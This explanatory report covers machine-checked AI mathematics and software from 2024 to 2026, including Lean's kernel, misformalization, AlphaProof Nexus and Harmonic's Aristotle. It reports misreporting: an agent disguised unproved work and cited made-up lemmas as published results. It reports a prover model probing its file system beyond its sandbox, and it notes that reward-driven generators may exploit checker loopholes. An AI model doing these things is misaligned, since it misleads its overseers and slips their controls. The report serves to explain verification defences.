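# Machine-checked AI output in mathematics and software, 2024 to 2026: what the checks establish

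## How checking the output replaces trusting the generator

Machine-checked AI output is mathematics, software or reasoning that an AI model (the generator) produces and a separate program (the checker) tests against the rules of a formal language. The checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, a verified program or a logical claim regardless of who or what produced it. Between 2024 and 2026, companies and researchers applied this method to olympiad problems, open questions in research mathematics, ordinary code and chatbot answers. In mathematics the usual checker was Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. People, and now models, state theorems in Lean, and it checks the proofs.

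Checking the output can replace trusting the generator because confirming an answer is often far easier than finding one. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone given the answer 83 × 97 can confirm it with a single multiplication, regardless of who or what supplied it. Formal proof extends this kind of checking to more complex claims. Even if a generator is wrong nine times out of ten, a user who relies only on output that passes the check loses time on the failures but does not believe them. Some mathematicians already work this way. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the weblog Computational Complexity, reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster published three results with Lean-verified proofs and held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it.

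In practice, output often does not have to pass a check before release. Some publishers release unchecked work alongside checked work, and Amazon's service for chatbots reports its findings without blocking any answer.

### From a sentence to something people use

Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes makes a convenient claim to follow through the process. In Lean it can look like this:

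```lean
theorem infinitely_many_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

The formal statement is that for every natural number n there is a prime p at least as large as n. Somebody had to decide that this means the same as the English sentence "there are infinitely many primes", which it does, since a finite list of primes would have a largest member. The generator then writes a proof, Lean accepts or rejects it, and people read a paper or a press release announcing that a machine has proved Euclid's theorem. Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the English, or whether the press release matches either.

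Software is checked in the same way. The claim might be "this function sorts a list", and the specification, a formal description of what the program must do, takes the place of the formal statement. A careless specification might require only that the output be in order, which a program that always returns the empty list would satisfy.

| Step | In mathematics | In software | Does the checker cover it? |
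|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in words → formal statement | A sentence becomes a Lean theorem statement | A requirement becomes a specification | No |
| Formal statement → proof or program | The proof must establish the statement | The program must meet the specification | Yes |
| Accepted object → what people read or run | A paper or announcement | Compiled code on real hardware | No |

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the verdict to mean what people take it to mean: the checker, the compiler, the runtime, the hardware and the formal statement. Engineers can change what it includes. June 2026 slides from the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, describe SampCert, a library of random samplers that Amazon uses to protect individuals' data in statistical queries. SampCert's developers proved the samplers correct in Lean but used their own extraction tool to turn the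 proved program into the deployed code, so the trusted base includes that tool instead of Lean's compiler.

### Lean's kernel, its axioms and "sorry"

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking that a term has the right type. People seldom write these terms by hand. They write tactics, short commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction", which Lean expands into a term that may be enormously long. Lean then passes the term to its kernel, a much smaller program that infers types, computes with definitions and decides whether two expressions are equal by definition. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that this split gives users a full-featured assistant while the trust rests on a small kernel with a minimal language. A bug in a tactic will normally produce a term that the kernel rejects, and so will a mistake in a proof written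 by an AI model.

The kernel can have bugs too, and some were found in 2026. One defence is to recheck proofs with a second kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents the first complete alternative to Lean's C++ kernel. It is written in Lean, runs 20% to 50% slower than the original, and can recheck all of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Other independent kernels are written in Rust. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, the disagreement indicates a defect in at least one of them.

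Mathlib held more than 270,000 theorems by over 750 contributors, according to the Lean FRO's June 2026 figures. A generator draws on those theorems as steps in its own proofs. The library's definitions matter even more, because formal statements are written with them. Euclid's theorem above uses Mathlib's `Nat.Prime`, and if that definition were wrong, every statement about primes that uses it would also be wrong.

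Lean's logic comes with three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty type, and `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal once a user has grouped them into classes. Users can add their own axioms, including false ones, so Lean tracks the axioms each proof depends on.

The best-known way to leave a gap in a Lean proof is to write `sorry` where the proof should go. Lean gives a warning but lets work on the rest of the file continue. Internally, `sorry` invokes an axiom, `sorryAx`, which according to Lean's documentation "can be used to prove anything", so a proof that relies on it doesn't establish its theorem. An editor will still mark a theorem as successful if its own proof is complete but relies on an earlier lemma that contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals such cases by including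 `sorryAx` in its list of the axioms the theorem depends on.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* is a checklist for evaluating a claimed proof. The first items are whether the code is in a project that fixes the versions of Lean and Mathlib, whether the project builds without errors, whether the build includes the file with the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only the three standard axioms. The last is whether the work proves what its author claims, which the community calls "more complex than it seems."

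These checks assume an honest author. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* uses "malicious" for code that goes out of its way to mislead or to exploit bugs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. The caution is reasonable even if no model has bad intentions, because a system rewarded when the checker accepts its output may find a loophole as easily as a proof. Lean code can also perform arbitrary actions while it builds, so a hostile file could tamper with the machine that checks it.

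For such cases the developers recommend a tool called comparator. It uses a principle that the researcher Rute (2025) had set out on the Lean forum, in which one party writes the theorem and an untrusted agent supplies only the proof. A trusted person puts the statement in a "challenge" file, typically with `sorry` in place of the proof, and lists the axioms that a solution may use. Comparator builds the generator's file inside a sandbox, exports the proof, replays it outside the sandbox through Lean's kernel or an independent one, and confirms that the theorem it proves matches the one in the challenge file. Users must still trust Lean's logic, comparator and its sandbox, and the statement that the trusted person wrote, and they must assume that the kernels in use don't all share a bug.

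### Checkers that rely on a solver

The two main program verifiers in the software cases are Dafny, which has its own programming language, and Verus, which works on Rust. Both turn the program and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas with arithmetic and data types can be satisfied. The best-known solver is Z3. For a function that should return the larger of two numbers, the solver in effect checks whether any two inputs give a result that is smaller than one of them or equal to neither. If the solver reports that no such inputs exist, the verifier accepts the function.

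This spares the author, human or AI, from writing out most of the proof, but it enlarges the trusted base. When a Lean tactic finds a proof, the kernel rechecks it. When Z3 reports that a formula has no solution, Dafny and Verus usually accept the result without using a small program to check the reasoning. The user must therefore also trust a large solver and the translation into formulas. The Lean FRO says in its slides that "Dafny has a vast TCB" (trusted computing base). This is a competitor's description, but the difference in design is real. The Lean FRO also says that proofs of whole programs with Z3 were brittle, because minor edits to the code could break them. Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3, started Lean in 2013 to combine such automation with interactive proof.

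When a solver or verifier is wrong, a false report of failure is easier to catch than a false report of success, because the tool can often supply an input on which the program is supposed to fail, and an engineer can run it. A report of success comes with no such test. Kind 2's *Proof Certificates* describes this problem for model checkers, which test whether a system can reach an unsafe state. Most of them provide no evidence when they report that a system is safe. Kind 2, itself a model checker, supplies a certificate that a separate proof checker can validate. Automated tools can therefore produce evidence for a small checker, but this requires extra machinery.

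### The rule for tools in aviation

Aviation engineers have long followed a similar rule. Two standards, DO-178C for airborne software and DO-330 for the tools that help to build it, set out when a tool needs "qualification", meaning evidence about the tool itself. The US regulator recognises both in the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group whose papers are not official policy, explains that a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. If engineers verify a code generator's output independently of the generator, the checker needs qualification but the generator does not. This can save a great deal of work, because a tool at the highest level must meet 76 objectives,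 while most tools that only verify must meet 14. However, Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* (2015) notes that an applicant with an unqualified generator may not cut back on testing, and that complex source code still needs some manual review. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues showed in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* that a qualified proof checker could validate Kind 2's certificates, which would spare engineers from qualifying Kind 2. All of this concerns conventional tools, but the approach is appealing for AI by analogy, because nobody knows how to produce such evidence about the inside of a language model, whereas engineers can examine a small checker.

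### True statements that mislead

A sound checker with an honest proof can still leave a reader with a false belief. Lean's natural numbers begin at 0 and include no negatives, so subtraction on them stops at zero:

```lean
theorem two_minus_three : 2 - 3 = 0 := by decide

theorem drop (n : ℕ) : n - (n + 1) = 0 := by omega
```

Here `decide` computes the answer, and `omega` is a tactic for simple arithmetic. The kernel correctly accepts both theorems, with no `sorry` and no unusual axiom, since both are true of the operation that the minus sign denotes here. A reader who takes it for ordinary subtraction will misread the theorems. Over the integers, which Lean writes as ℤ, the second expression equals −1, as expected.

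Lean's natural-number subtraction deliberately returns 0 when the ordinary answer would be negative. mathlib's *Partial predecessor and partial subtraction on the natural numbers* describes this zero as a "garbage value". Newcomers keep running into it. In Thomas (2018), *nat subtraction*, a Lean forum thread, a beginner asks why 5 − 6 gives 0, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard answers that the minus sign is used for convenience and doesn't mean mathematical subtraction. When Weng (2023) asked about 0 − 1, another user explained that the alternative would require a proof, at every subtraction, that the second number is no larger than the first.

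In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, and this convention can do harm in two ways. It makes the schoolbook identity (a − b) + b = a false for natural numbers, because 2 − 3 + 3 gives 3, so we learn nothing about ordinary arithmetic when a generator fails to prove it. The harm is worse when the convention accidentally makes a problem easy or turns it into a different one, because the proof is then accepted and claimed as a success.

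A misformalization is a formal statement whose meaning differs from that of its natural-language original. In *Lean Atlas*, Yanahama and Sannai (2026) call this fault "semantic hallucination" when it occurs in AI-generated work. In their example, a model that formalizes "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the type of number can end up with 3/2 = 1, which is provable because division of natural numbers discards the remainder. The patterns they collect from earlier research include mismatched definitions, missing or superfluous assumptions, a changed goal, and quantifiers with the wrong scope. The risk grows with autoformalization, in which an AI model translates ordinary language into a formal language, because the generator may then have written the statement as well as its proof.

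Superfluous assumptions deserve an example of their own, because they can empty a theorem of content altogether:

```lean
theorem strange (n : ℕ) (h1 : n < 3) (h2 : 5 < n) : 2 + 2 = 5 := by omega
```

This theorem states that if n is below 3 and also above 5, then 2 + 2 = 5. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem never applies to anything. Logicians say that it is vacuously true. The kernel checks whether the conclusion follows from the hypotheses, and from contradictory hypotheses everything follows. Nobody would fall for this one, but the contradiction can hide:

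```lean
theorem overdraft (balance withdrawal fee : ℕ)
    (h : balance - withdrawal < 0) : fee = 1000000 := by omega
```

This outrageous-looking rule about bank charges for customers who overdraw applies to no one, because `balance - withdrawal` is a natural number and can never be below zero. A clash between two conditions is much harder to spot in a specification with forty of them. One easy safeguard is to ask for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses before accepting the conclusion.

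Names and notation can mislead as well. The Lean community points out that an author can name a complicated statement `TheRiemannHypothesis` when it states something else, or redefine the natural numbers so that another claim looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of several famous problems against the mathematics. For anything else, the community wants a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

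Yanahama and Sannai's tool, Lean Compass, lets that expert skip whatever appears only inside a theorem's proof, because it cannot change what the theorem means and the kernel checks it. The expert still has to read the definitions used in the theorem's statement and the definitions those depend on. For the main theorem in a formalization of Carleson's theorem, a deep result about Fourier series, this cut 1,963 project-specific declarations to 5. In a cryptography project made up mostly of definitions, the average reduction was only 27%. The counts exclude Mathlib and Lean's standard library, which the method assumes are correct, and the number of declarations is only a rough guide to how long a person needs to understand them.

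## AlphaProof: from the 2024 olympiad to open problems

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaProof to find proofs in Lean. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry scored at the level of a silver medallist on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious mathematics contest for school pupils. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025), published in Nature sixteen months later, describes the method. In 2026 a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, attempted hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

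### Proof as a game

While a proof is unfinished, Lean keeps a list of goals. Each goal consists of something to prove and the facts available for proving it. Here is a small theorem about a positive number x:

```lean
theorem small (x : ℝ) (h : 0 < x) : 0 < x + 1 ∧ x < x + 1 := by
  constructor
  · linarith
  · linarith
```

The proof starts with one goal, the whole statement. The tactic `constructor` splits the "and" into two goals, and `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, closes each of them. AlphaProof treats proving a statement as a one-player game. The position is the list of open goals, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when the list is empty. Lean rejects any tactic that doesn't apply.

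AlphaProof searches for proofs with a method taken from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates how good a position is, and a tree search uses both to decide which lines to follow. *AlphaProof Paper*, domrigby's notes on a blog post by the co-author Julian Schrittwieser, describes a search tree whose nodes are unfinished Lean proofs. AlphaProof uses a language model to write candidate tactics because a Lean tactic may contain an arbitrary expression, such as the number or function that makes a construction work, so the options can't all be listed the way legal chess moves can.

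Some proof steps split a goal into several, all of which must be proved. `constructor` leaves two goals here, and induction leaves at least two. According to domrigby's notes, AlphaProof's search passes back the score of the hardest goal. If it used the average, nine easy goals would mask the low score of a hopeless tenth.

### Training on the checker's verdicts

DeepMind started from a pre-trained language model but had little Lean to train it on, because people have written far less mathematics in Lean than in ordinary language. The company therefore fine-tuned a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to translate problems into Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports about one million original problems. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the Nature paper, reports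 80 million formal statements. That is about eighty per problem, so many must be alternative translations of the same original.

AlphaProof then trained in a loop. It took a formal statement and tried to prove it true or false. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, DeepMind used it to train the network further, and the improved network could solve harder problems. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results. The reward depended on whether Lean accepted the proof, so nobody had to write model solutions or grade attempts. The loop ran for weeks before the olympiad and covered millions of problems.

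Many of the translations were wrong. A summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* on the DAIR.AI Academy site gives the translator a 60% success rate on the first attempt. A wrong translation wastes some computing time, but AlphaProof can still learn valid reasoning from it, because Lean checks each argument against the statement as written. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that x + 1/x is at least 2 for every positive x, and the translator leaves out "positive". The statement is now false, since x = −1 gives −2, and AlphaProof can earn a reward by disproving it. If a mistranslation instead makes the statement trivially true, AlphaProof gets an easy exercise.

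A faulty checker would do much more harm in this loop than a faulty translator, because the training would reward any invalid proof the checker accepted.

Bad translations matter more in a published result than in training, because a valid proof of a neighbouring statement doesn't answer the question readers care about. Eighty versions of a problem are useful for practice, but someone has to choose a single version and publicly vouch for it.

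For the hardest problems, AlphaProof could also keep training during the attempt. It generated variations of the problem, learned from those it proved, and returned to the original. The Nature paper calls this test-time reinforcement learning and reports millions of variants. For a problem about all functions with some property, a variant might assume that the function is increasing or ask only about whole numbers. The variants serve only as practice, so nobody has to check them against an English problem statement.

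### Four olympiad problems out of six

For the contest, people translated the six problems into formal language by hand instead of relying on the automatic translator. DeepMind didn't name these people in its announcement, but it credited nine Lean experts with advice and contributions.

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, which combines a language model with a symbolic engine for geometry, solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the problem's formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so the four complete solutions earned 28 points out of 42, one short of the gold-medal threshold. Of the 609 human contestants, 58 won gold.

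Contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours each. DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, so they earned at least some of their 28 points after exceeding the contestants' time limit.

Some olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and this causes a difficulty in Lean, because the answer has to appear in the theorem. Google DeepMind had its system generate candidate answers and then try to prove or disprove each one. The acknowledgements credit two researchers with leading the "informal" systems, including the one for determining final answers. These systems could be wrong without much risk, since a wrong candidate has no valid proof. However, Lean can't tell whether a correct candidate is of any use. Consider the problem "find all natural numbers n with n² = 2n":

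```lean
theorem useful : {n : ℕ | n ^ 2 = 2 * n} = {0, 2} := by sorry

theorem useless : {n : ℕ | n ^ 2 = 2 * n} = {n : ℕ | n ^ 2 = 2 * n} := rfl
```

The first theorem gives the answer, 0 and 2, with its proof omitted here. The second states only that the set of solutions equals itself, and Lean accepts it immediately. A contestant who submitted the second would get no marks because graders require an explicit answer, but Lean does not check for one.

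Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the 2024 Problem Selection Committee, graded that year's solutions under the IMO's rules. Lean had already checked each step of AlphaProof's reasoning. When graders award full marks, they also accept that the solution answers the problem as set, and no checker can verify that.

At the 2025 olympiad, Google reached gold-medal level with an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which Google's *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative* describes as an enhanced reasoning mode. It wrote its proofs in natural language rather than a formal one, which removed the hand translation and the risk that a formal statement would differ from the problem. But no machine checked each step, so the assurance came entirely from human graders. That is reasonable for six problems when expert graders are available, but it scales badly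 because a specialist has to read the whole of every informal argument. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* also contrasts formal systems, whose proofs a compiler checks, with informal ones, whose arguments human experts must check.

### AlphaProof Nexus and its sketches

DeepMind returned to Lean for open problems. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) introduced AlphaProof Nexus, a framework for building agents that query a language model and the Lean compiler. A general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes the proof, and AlphaProof becomes an optional tool for filling in individual steps.

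The user supplies a Lean file with the theorem, a `sorry` in place of the proof, and markers around the parts that the agent may edit. In shortened form, the file for problem 125 in a well-known catalogue contains this:

```lean
theorem erdos_125 : answer(default) ↔ 0 < (A + B).lowerDensity := by
  sorry
```

A is the set of numbers whose digits in base 3 are all 0 or 1, and B is the corresponding set in base 4. The set A + B consists of every sum of a number from A and a number from B. Its lower density is the lower limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers up to N that belong to it. The agent may replace `default` with an answer and `sorry` with a proof, but may not change anything else. It answered `False`, meaning that the lower density is zero, and proved that answer.

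The agents work on Lean files that compile but may still contain `sorry`, which the paper calls sketches. Each `sorry`, a defect in a finished proof, marks exactly where a sketch has a gap. The model can write a plan as a chain of unproved lemmas and then work on them one at a time. In a run on problem 125, AlphaProof closed every gap except one. The model assessed the remaining lemma as combining too many steps and split it into three smaller ones, which AlphaProof then proved.

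The simplest version, which the paper calls the basic agent, runs several copies of this process that share nothing with each other. Each copy edits its sketch, compiles it, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. If gaps remain when a session ends, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next session starts from the annotated file. All the copies stop as soon as one has a complete proof.

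The "full-featured" agent adds AlphaProof and a shared search, in which ten copies of the agent draw sketches from a common database and put improved ones back. Lean can check whether a file compiles and whether gaps remain, but not which of two unfinished sketches is more promising. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks sketches in groups of seven for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system converts the rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and picks the next sketch to develop from the 64 highest-rated, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. Another shared store records every gap that AlphaProof has already proved or disproved, so that no copy repeats that work.

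Poor rankings would not make an accepted proof less reliable, because the rankings affect only where the search goes. To be accepted, a proof must pass SafeVerify, a tool that does much the same job as comparator. DeepMind also compiled the generated files in isolated containers. *h1* (2026), an October paper on a later prover, gives some reason for that precaution. It reports that its model tried to explore the file system through Lean's interactive session. To discourage the model from wasting its budget, the researchers then told it that the session was isolated.

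Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at a sample of failed runs. The agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that slightly reworded the theorem, and it kept doing so after the researchers told it not to. In several cases it described an unproved lemma as an established result from the literature, but the researchers found that it had made the result up. A tired reader could easily miss a confident reference to a made-up lemma in a natural-language proof. In these Lean files, every such lemma still had `sorry` in place of a proof, so none of the files could count as a solution.

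### Nine Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's online catalogue lists more than 1,200 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. In early February 2026, the open-source repository Formal Conjectures held Lean statements for 353 of them. DeepMind ran the full-featured agent on all 353, with a limit of 3,000 sessions per problem, and it solved nine, or about 2.5%. Attempting all 353 rules out one kind of cherry-picking, though the researchers acknowledge that the repository favours problems that are easy to write in Lean.

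The nine Erdős problems are separate formal statements from seven catalogue entries, with two each from entries 12 and 741. Two are variants of the main question in their entry, and one of these, for problem 26, is a generalization that Erdős didn't pose. The answer to the second part of problem 12 implies the answer to the first, although the agent found the two proofs independently. The third part of problem 12 is still open.

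One of these proofs answers the first part of problem 12, which Erdős and Sárközy posed in 1970. The problem is about infinite sets of positive whole numbers in which no element divides the sum of two larger elements. The question is whether such a set can be dense enough that the number of elements up to N stays above some fixed multiple of √N for all large N. The agent proved that it can by building the set from widely spaced blocks. Each block has its own odd prime. Every number in the block is a multiple of that prime and leaves remainder 1 when divided by the prime of any earlier block.

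Now take an element a and two larger elements b and c. If b or c comes from a later block than a, then b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by the prime of a's block. The prime therefore doesn't divide b + c, and neither does a, which is a multiple of the prime. If all three are in the same block, the only multiple of a that b + c could equal is 2a, because the block's largest element is at most 10% above its starting point. The agent rules this out by choosing the numbers in each block so that no three are evenly spaced.

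That last precaution is unnecessary. Both b and c are larger than a, so their sum is larger than 2a whatever their spacing. Lean accepts a valid proof even if parts of it are unnecessary. After DeepMind had shared its solutions, it emerged that a minor adjustment to the construction in the original 1970 paper would also have answered the questions. The theorem is still proved, but the 56 years the problem stayed open are evidently a poor measure of how hard it was.

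The formal statement also matters because summaries can be inaccurate. The paper's theorem for this problem uses a lower limit, so the bound holds for all sufficiently large N. The entry in the paper's table of results is the weaker claim that the bound holds "infinitely often". A reader can find out which claim the agent proved by reading the Lean theorem.

DeepMind puts the computing cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem. That excludes the other 344 attempts, and the paper says that finding the tractable problems was a significant expense. The researchers later ran the basic agent on the nine solved problems and were surprised that it could solve all of them. The full-featured agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on problems 125 and 138 but cost about twice as much on most of the others. The comparison covers only problems that the full-featured agent had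 already solved, so it can't show how the basic agent would have done on the rest. Neither AlphaProof on its own nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

General models have therefore taken over much of the work of a specialized prover, and later work also suggests this. *h1* succeeded on five of the six Nexus problems it attempted and failed on problem 125 because Lean timed out. *OEIS Open* (2026) used considerably simpler agents on number-sequence conjectures.

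### Wrong statements and the people who caught them

Two of the Erdős problems, 125 and 741, had faulty statements when the agent first solved them. Their English wording referred to the "density" of a set without saying which kind, so even a perfectly literal translation would have carried the fault into Lean. The agent found proofs using natural density, the limit of the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set. For some sets that share has no limit, so mathematicians also use a lower and an upper density, which always exist. After the agent's proofs exposed the ambiguity, the wording changed to "lower density" in problem 125 and "upper density" in the first part of problem 741, and the agent solved the corrected versions too.

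After each Erdős solution, experts on DeepMind's team checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture, so they were reviewing their own company's result. The statements came from the Formal Conjectures repository, which wasn't fully independent either, since five of the eleven people who wrote its paper also co-wrote the Nexus paper. But the repository is open and DeepMind has published the proofs, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

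The second large experiment gave AI models a much larger role in choosing and formalizing the statements. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) records number sequences along with facts and conjectures about them. DeepMind began with 2,649 open conjectures from the OEIS and asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting, not famous, and suitable for automated proof. An agent based on Gemini translated them into Lean. Upgrading Lean eliminated eight, leaving 492. The full-featured agent proved 44 of these, or about 9%.

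Because an AI model had written the formal statements, DeepMind required the agent to prove "test lemmas" before attempting a conjecture. These showed that the formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence in the encyclopedia. For the primes, a test lemma might confirm that the sequence starts 2, 3, 5, 7. Test lemmas catch many bad definitions, but they miss errors that appear only later in the sequence. They also don't check whether the conjecture itself was translated correctly. If the original says that infinitely many terms are even and the translation says only that at least one is, every test lemma will still pass.

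The figure of 44 therefore depends on people as well as on Lean. It counts the conjectures that a manual review found to be both correctly formalized and previously unproven. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but it has no record of what mathematicians have already published, so people must always judge whether a theorem is new.

Problem 57 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems asks whether two particular spaces of functions are the same. The agent settled the question for real-valued functions, and Lean correctly verified the proof, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued functions. Only he, as the person who had posed the problem, could say that the proof answered a different question. The agent couldn't immediately prove the complex version. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample, the team wrote a formal statement that it worked, and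 the agent proved that statement.

In one optimization experiment, the researchers let the agent change a formula in the theorem, the step-size schedule of an algorithm. The agent found a new schedule and proved that the algorithm converges faster with it than earlier work had shown. As with the olympiad's "find the answer" problems, a person has to judge whether the answer is worth having.

### What the Lean files support

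DeepMind has put all the Lean proofs from the Nexus paper in a public repository, so anyone can recheck them without relying on DeepMind's description of the search. Readers still depend on DeepMind's reviewers, and on anyone else who has checked, to confirm that the formal statements match the catalogue or the encyclopedia.

The 2024 claim of "silver-medal level" performance rests on more than Lean's checks. AlphaProof produced three of the four solutions, worth 21 of the 28 points, and Lean checked those. AlphaGeometry 2 and its symbolic geometry engine produced the fourth, worth seven points. Gowers and Myers judged that all four solutions deserved full marks under the contest rules.

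The medal also compares the systems with 609 human contestants, but this comparison is less rigorous than the proofs. DeepMind's systems had days where the contestants had hours, and people had translated the problems for the systems. A contestant's silver medal also suggests a certain breadth of ability, whereas these systems scored nothing in combinatorics. Still, the contestants' results are evidence of how hard the problems were, which Lean does not check. Of the 609 contestants, 604 didn't solve the hardest problem that AlphaProof solved.

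## Harmonic's Aristotle: an olympiad result and the Erdős problems

Harmonic, an AI start-up, makes a prover called Aristotle that also works in Lean. In July 2025 the company announced a gold-medal-level result on that year's olympiad problems, and a few months later people began using Aristotle on open problems from the Erdős catalogue. Harmonic treats the checker as its main selling point. In *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, it complains that AI tools have turned their users into "human verifiers" of machine output. Harmonic has Lean verify every solution "down to foundational axioms", and it says that the olympiad proofs therefore "did not require human checking". *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* extends the promise to computer code.

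The argument is right about proofs, with one exception described below. But someone still has to read the statement, and on the Erdős problems that took a lot of work.

### Search, lemmas and geometry

Harmonic's technical report *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system with three parts: one searches for proofs in Lean, one reasons in ordinary language and proposes lemmas, and one solves geometry problems.

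The search takes a Lean file with gaps marked `sorry` and tries to fill them, much as AlphaProof does. It merges positions that differ only superficially, so two routes to the same goal share one search. It can also try to prove the opposite of a goal, so it doesn't spend hours on a false statement. When Harmonic ran Aristotle on a few chapters of the Lean version of a textbook by the Fields medallist Terence Tao, this ability led it to find four exercises that were false as written and give a counterexample to each.

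The second component provides the plan that long proofs need. A language model writes an informal proof of the theorem, then reorganises it as a series of lemmas with very short proofs. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and uses Lean's error messages to correct them. To show that n³ − n is always divisible by 6, for example, the model might propose one lemma for divisibility by 2, another for divisibility by 3 and a third that combines them. The search then attempts the lemmas before the theorem.

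Aristotle often fails to prove some of the lemmas. It then marks each lemma as proved or unproved and returns the list to the language model, which keeps the proved lemmas and adds new ones. The prompt asks the model to consider whether the plan is unworkable, or is sound but contains steps too large for the search. In large runs, Harmonic also retrains the model on records of the failed attempts before trying again.

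The model also mistranslates some lemmas from the English plan, but this does little harm. A lemma matters only if the proof of the main theorem uses it, and Lean checks that use. A mistranslated lemma may be useless or may happen to help. The main theorem lacks this protection because no later step in the file depends on its meaning.

The geometry solver, Yuclid, works outside Lean. It finds the geometric rules that hold numerically in a diagram, then tries to deduce those facts exactly using linear algebra on lengths, their logarithms and their squares. Squared lengths are convenient for expressing right angles, because AB is perpendicular to CD if and only if AC² + BD² = AD² + BC².

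### Five problems out of six

A contestant needed full marks on five of the six problems to win gold in 2025, and Aristotle solved five. Neither Aristotle nor the other AI systems with gold-level scores solved the last one. Harmonic used a model with more than 200 billion parameters and ran many copies of the lemma system in parallel.

As with AlphaProof, people translated the problems into Lean. According to *Aristotle*, they formalized nothing else, and the system translated all the lemmas itself. When a problem asked for an unknown value, such as the constant 4 in Problem 3, a language model with programming tools first suggested candidates.

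Formalization also corrected mistakes in the model's informal reasoning. Problem 4 is about infinite sequences in which each term is computed from the divisors of the previous one. In one draft, the model wrote that once such a sequence falls, it becomes strictly decreasing and must therefore settle at a constant value, which a strictly decreasing sequence can't do. The draft had mixed up sequences that fall at every step, sequences that never rise and sequences that fall at least once. Aristotle kept the main idea and filled the gap while writing the Lean proof.

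Harmonic published its solutions on GitHub. According to the technical report, the repository holds Lean statements and proofs for Problems 1 to 5. These include the geometry problem, so a reader can check that proof in Lean without having to trust Yuclid, which works outside Lean.

The phrase "down to foundational axioms" needs qualifying. In a Lean forum thread, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), Niels Voss recalled that Harmonic's olympiad proofs used `native_decide`. With this tactic, Lean compiles a calculation, runs it as ordinary machine code and accepts the answer. The proof then depends on an axiom outside Lean's standard three and on trusting the compiler. Lean users have repeatedly exploited compiler bugs to prove false statements this way. According to Voss, Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reviewed Harmonic's uses of the tactic by hand and concluded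 that they were fine, if a bit scary, because they caused runtime errors. So a person had to check part of the proofs, in addition to the people who wrote the statements.

### Problem 124: the easier of two questions

On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) reported on the Lean forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, that Aristotle had proved problem 124 "all by itself". The mathematician Boris Alexeev had run the system, and according to Tao it took hours.

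In this problem, Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of given bases, using each power at most once. He asked this for any set of bases d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, the bases 3, 4 and 7 give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power of each base, since d⁰ = 1. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the entry in the Formal Conjectures repository, now has a separate theorem for each version. Their conclusions look almost the same:

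```lean
n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0   -- the version Aristotle proved
n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d k   -- the harder version, with k ≠ 0
```

The last argument is the smallest exponent allowed. The harder version also requires that the bases have no common factor. Without that condition it would be false because, for instance, sums of positive powers of even bases are always even.

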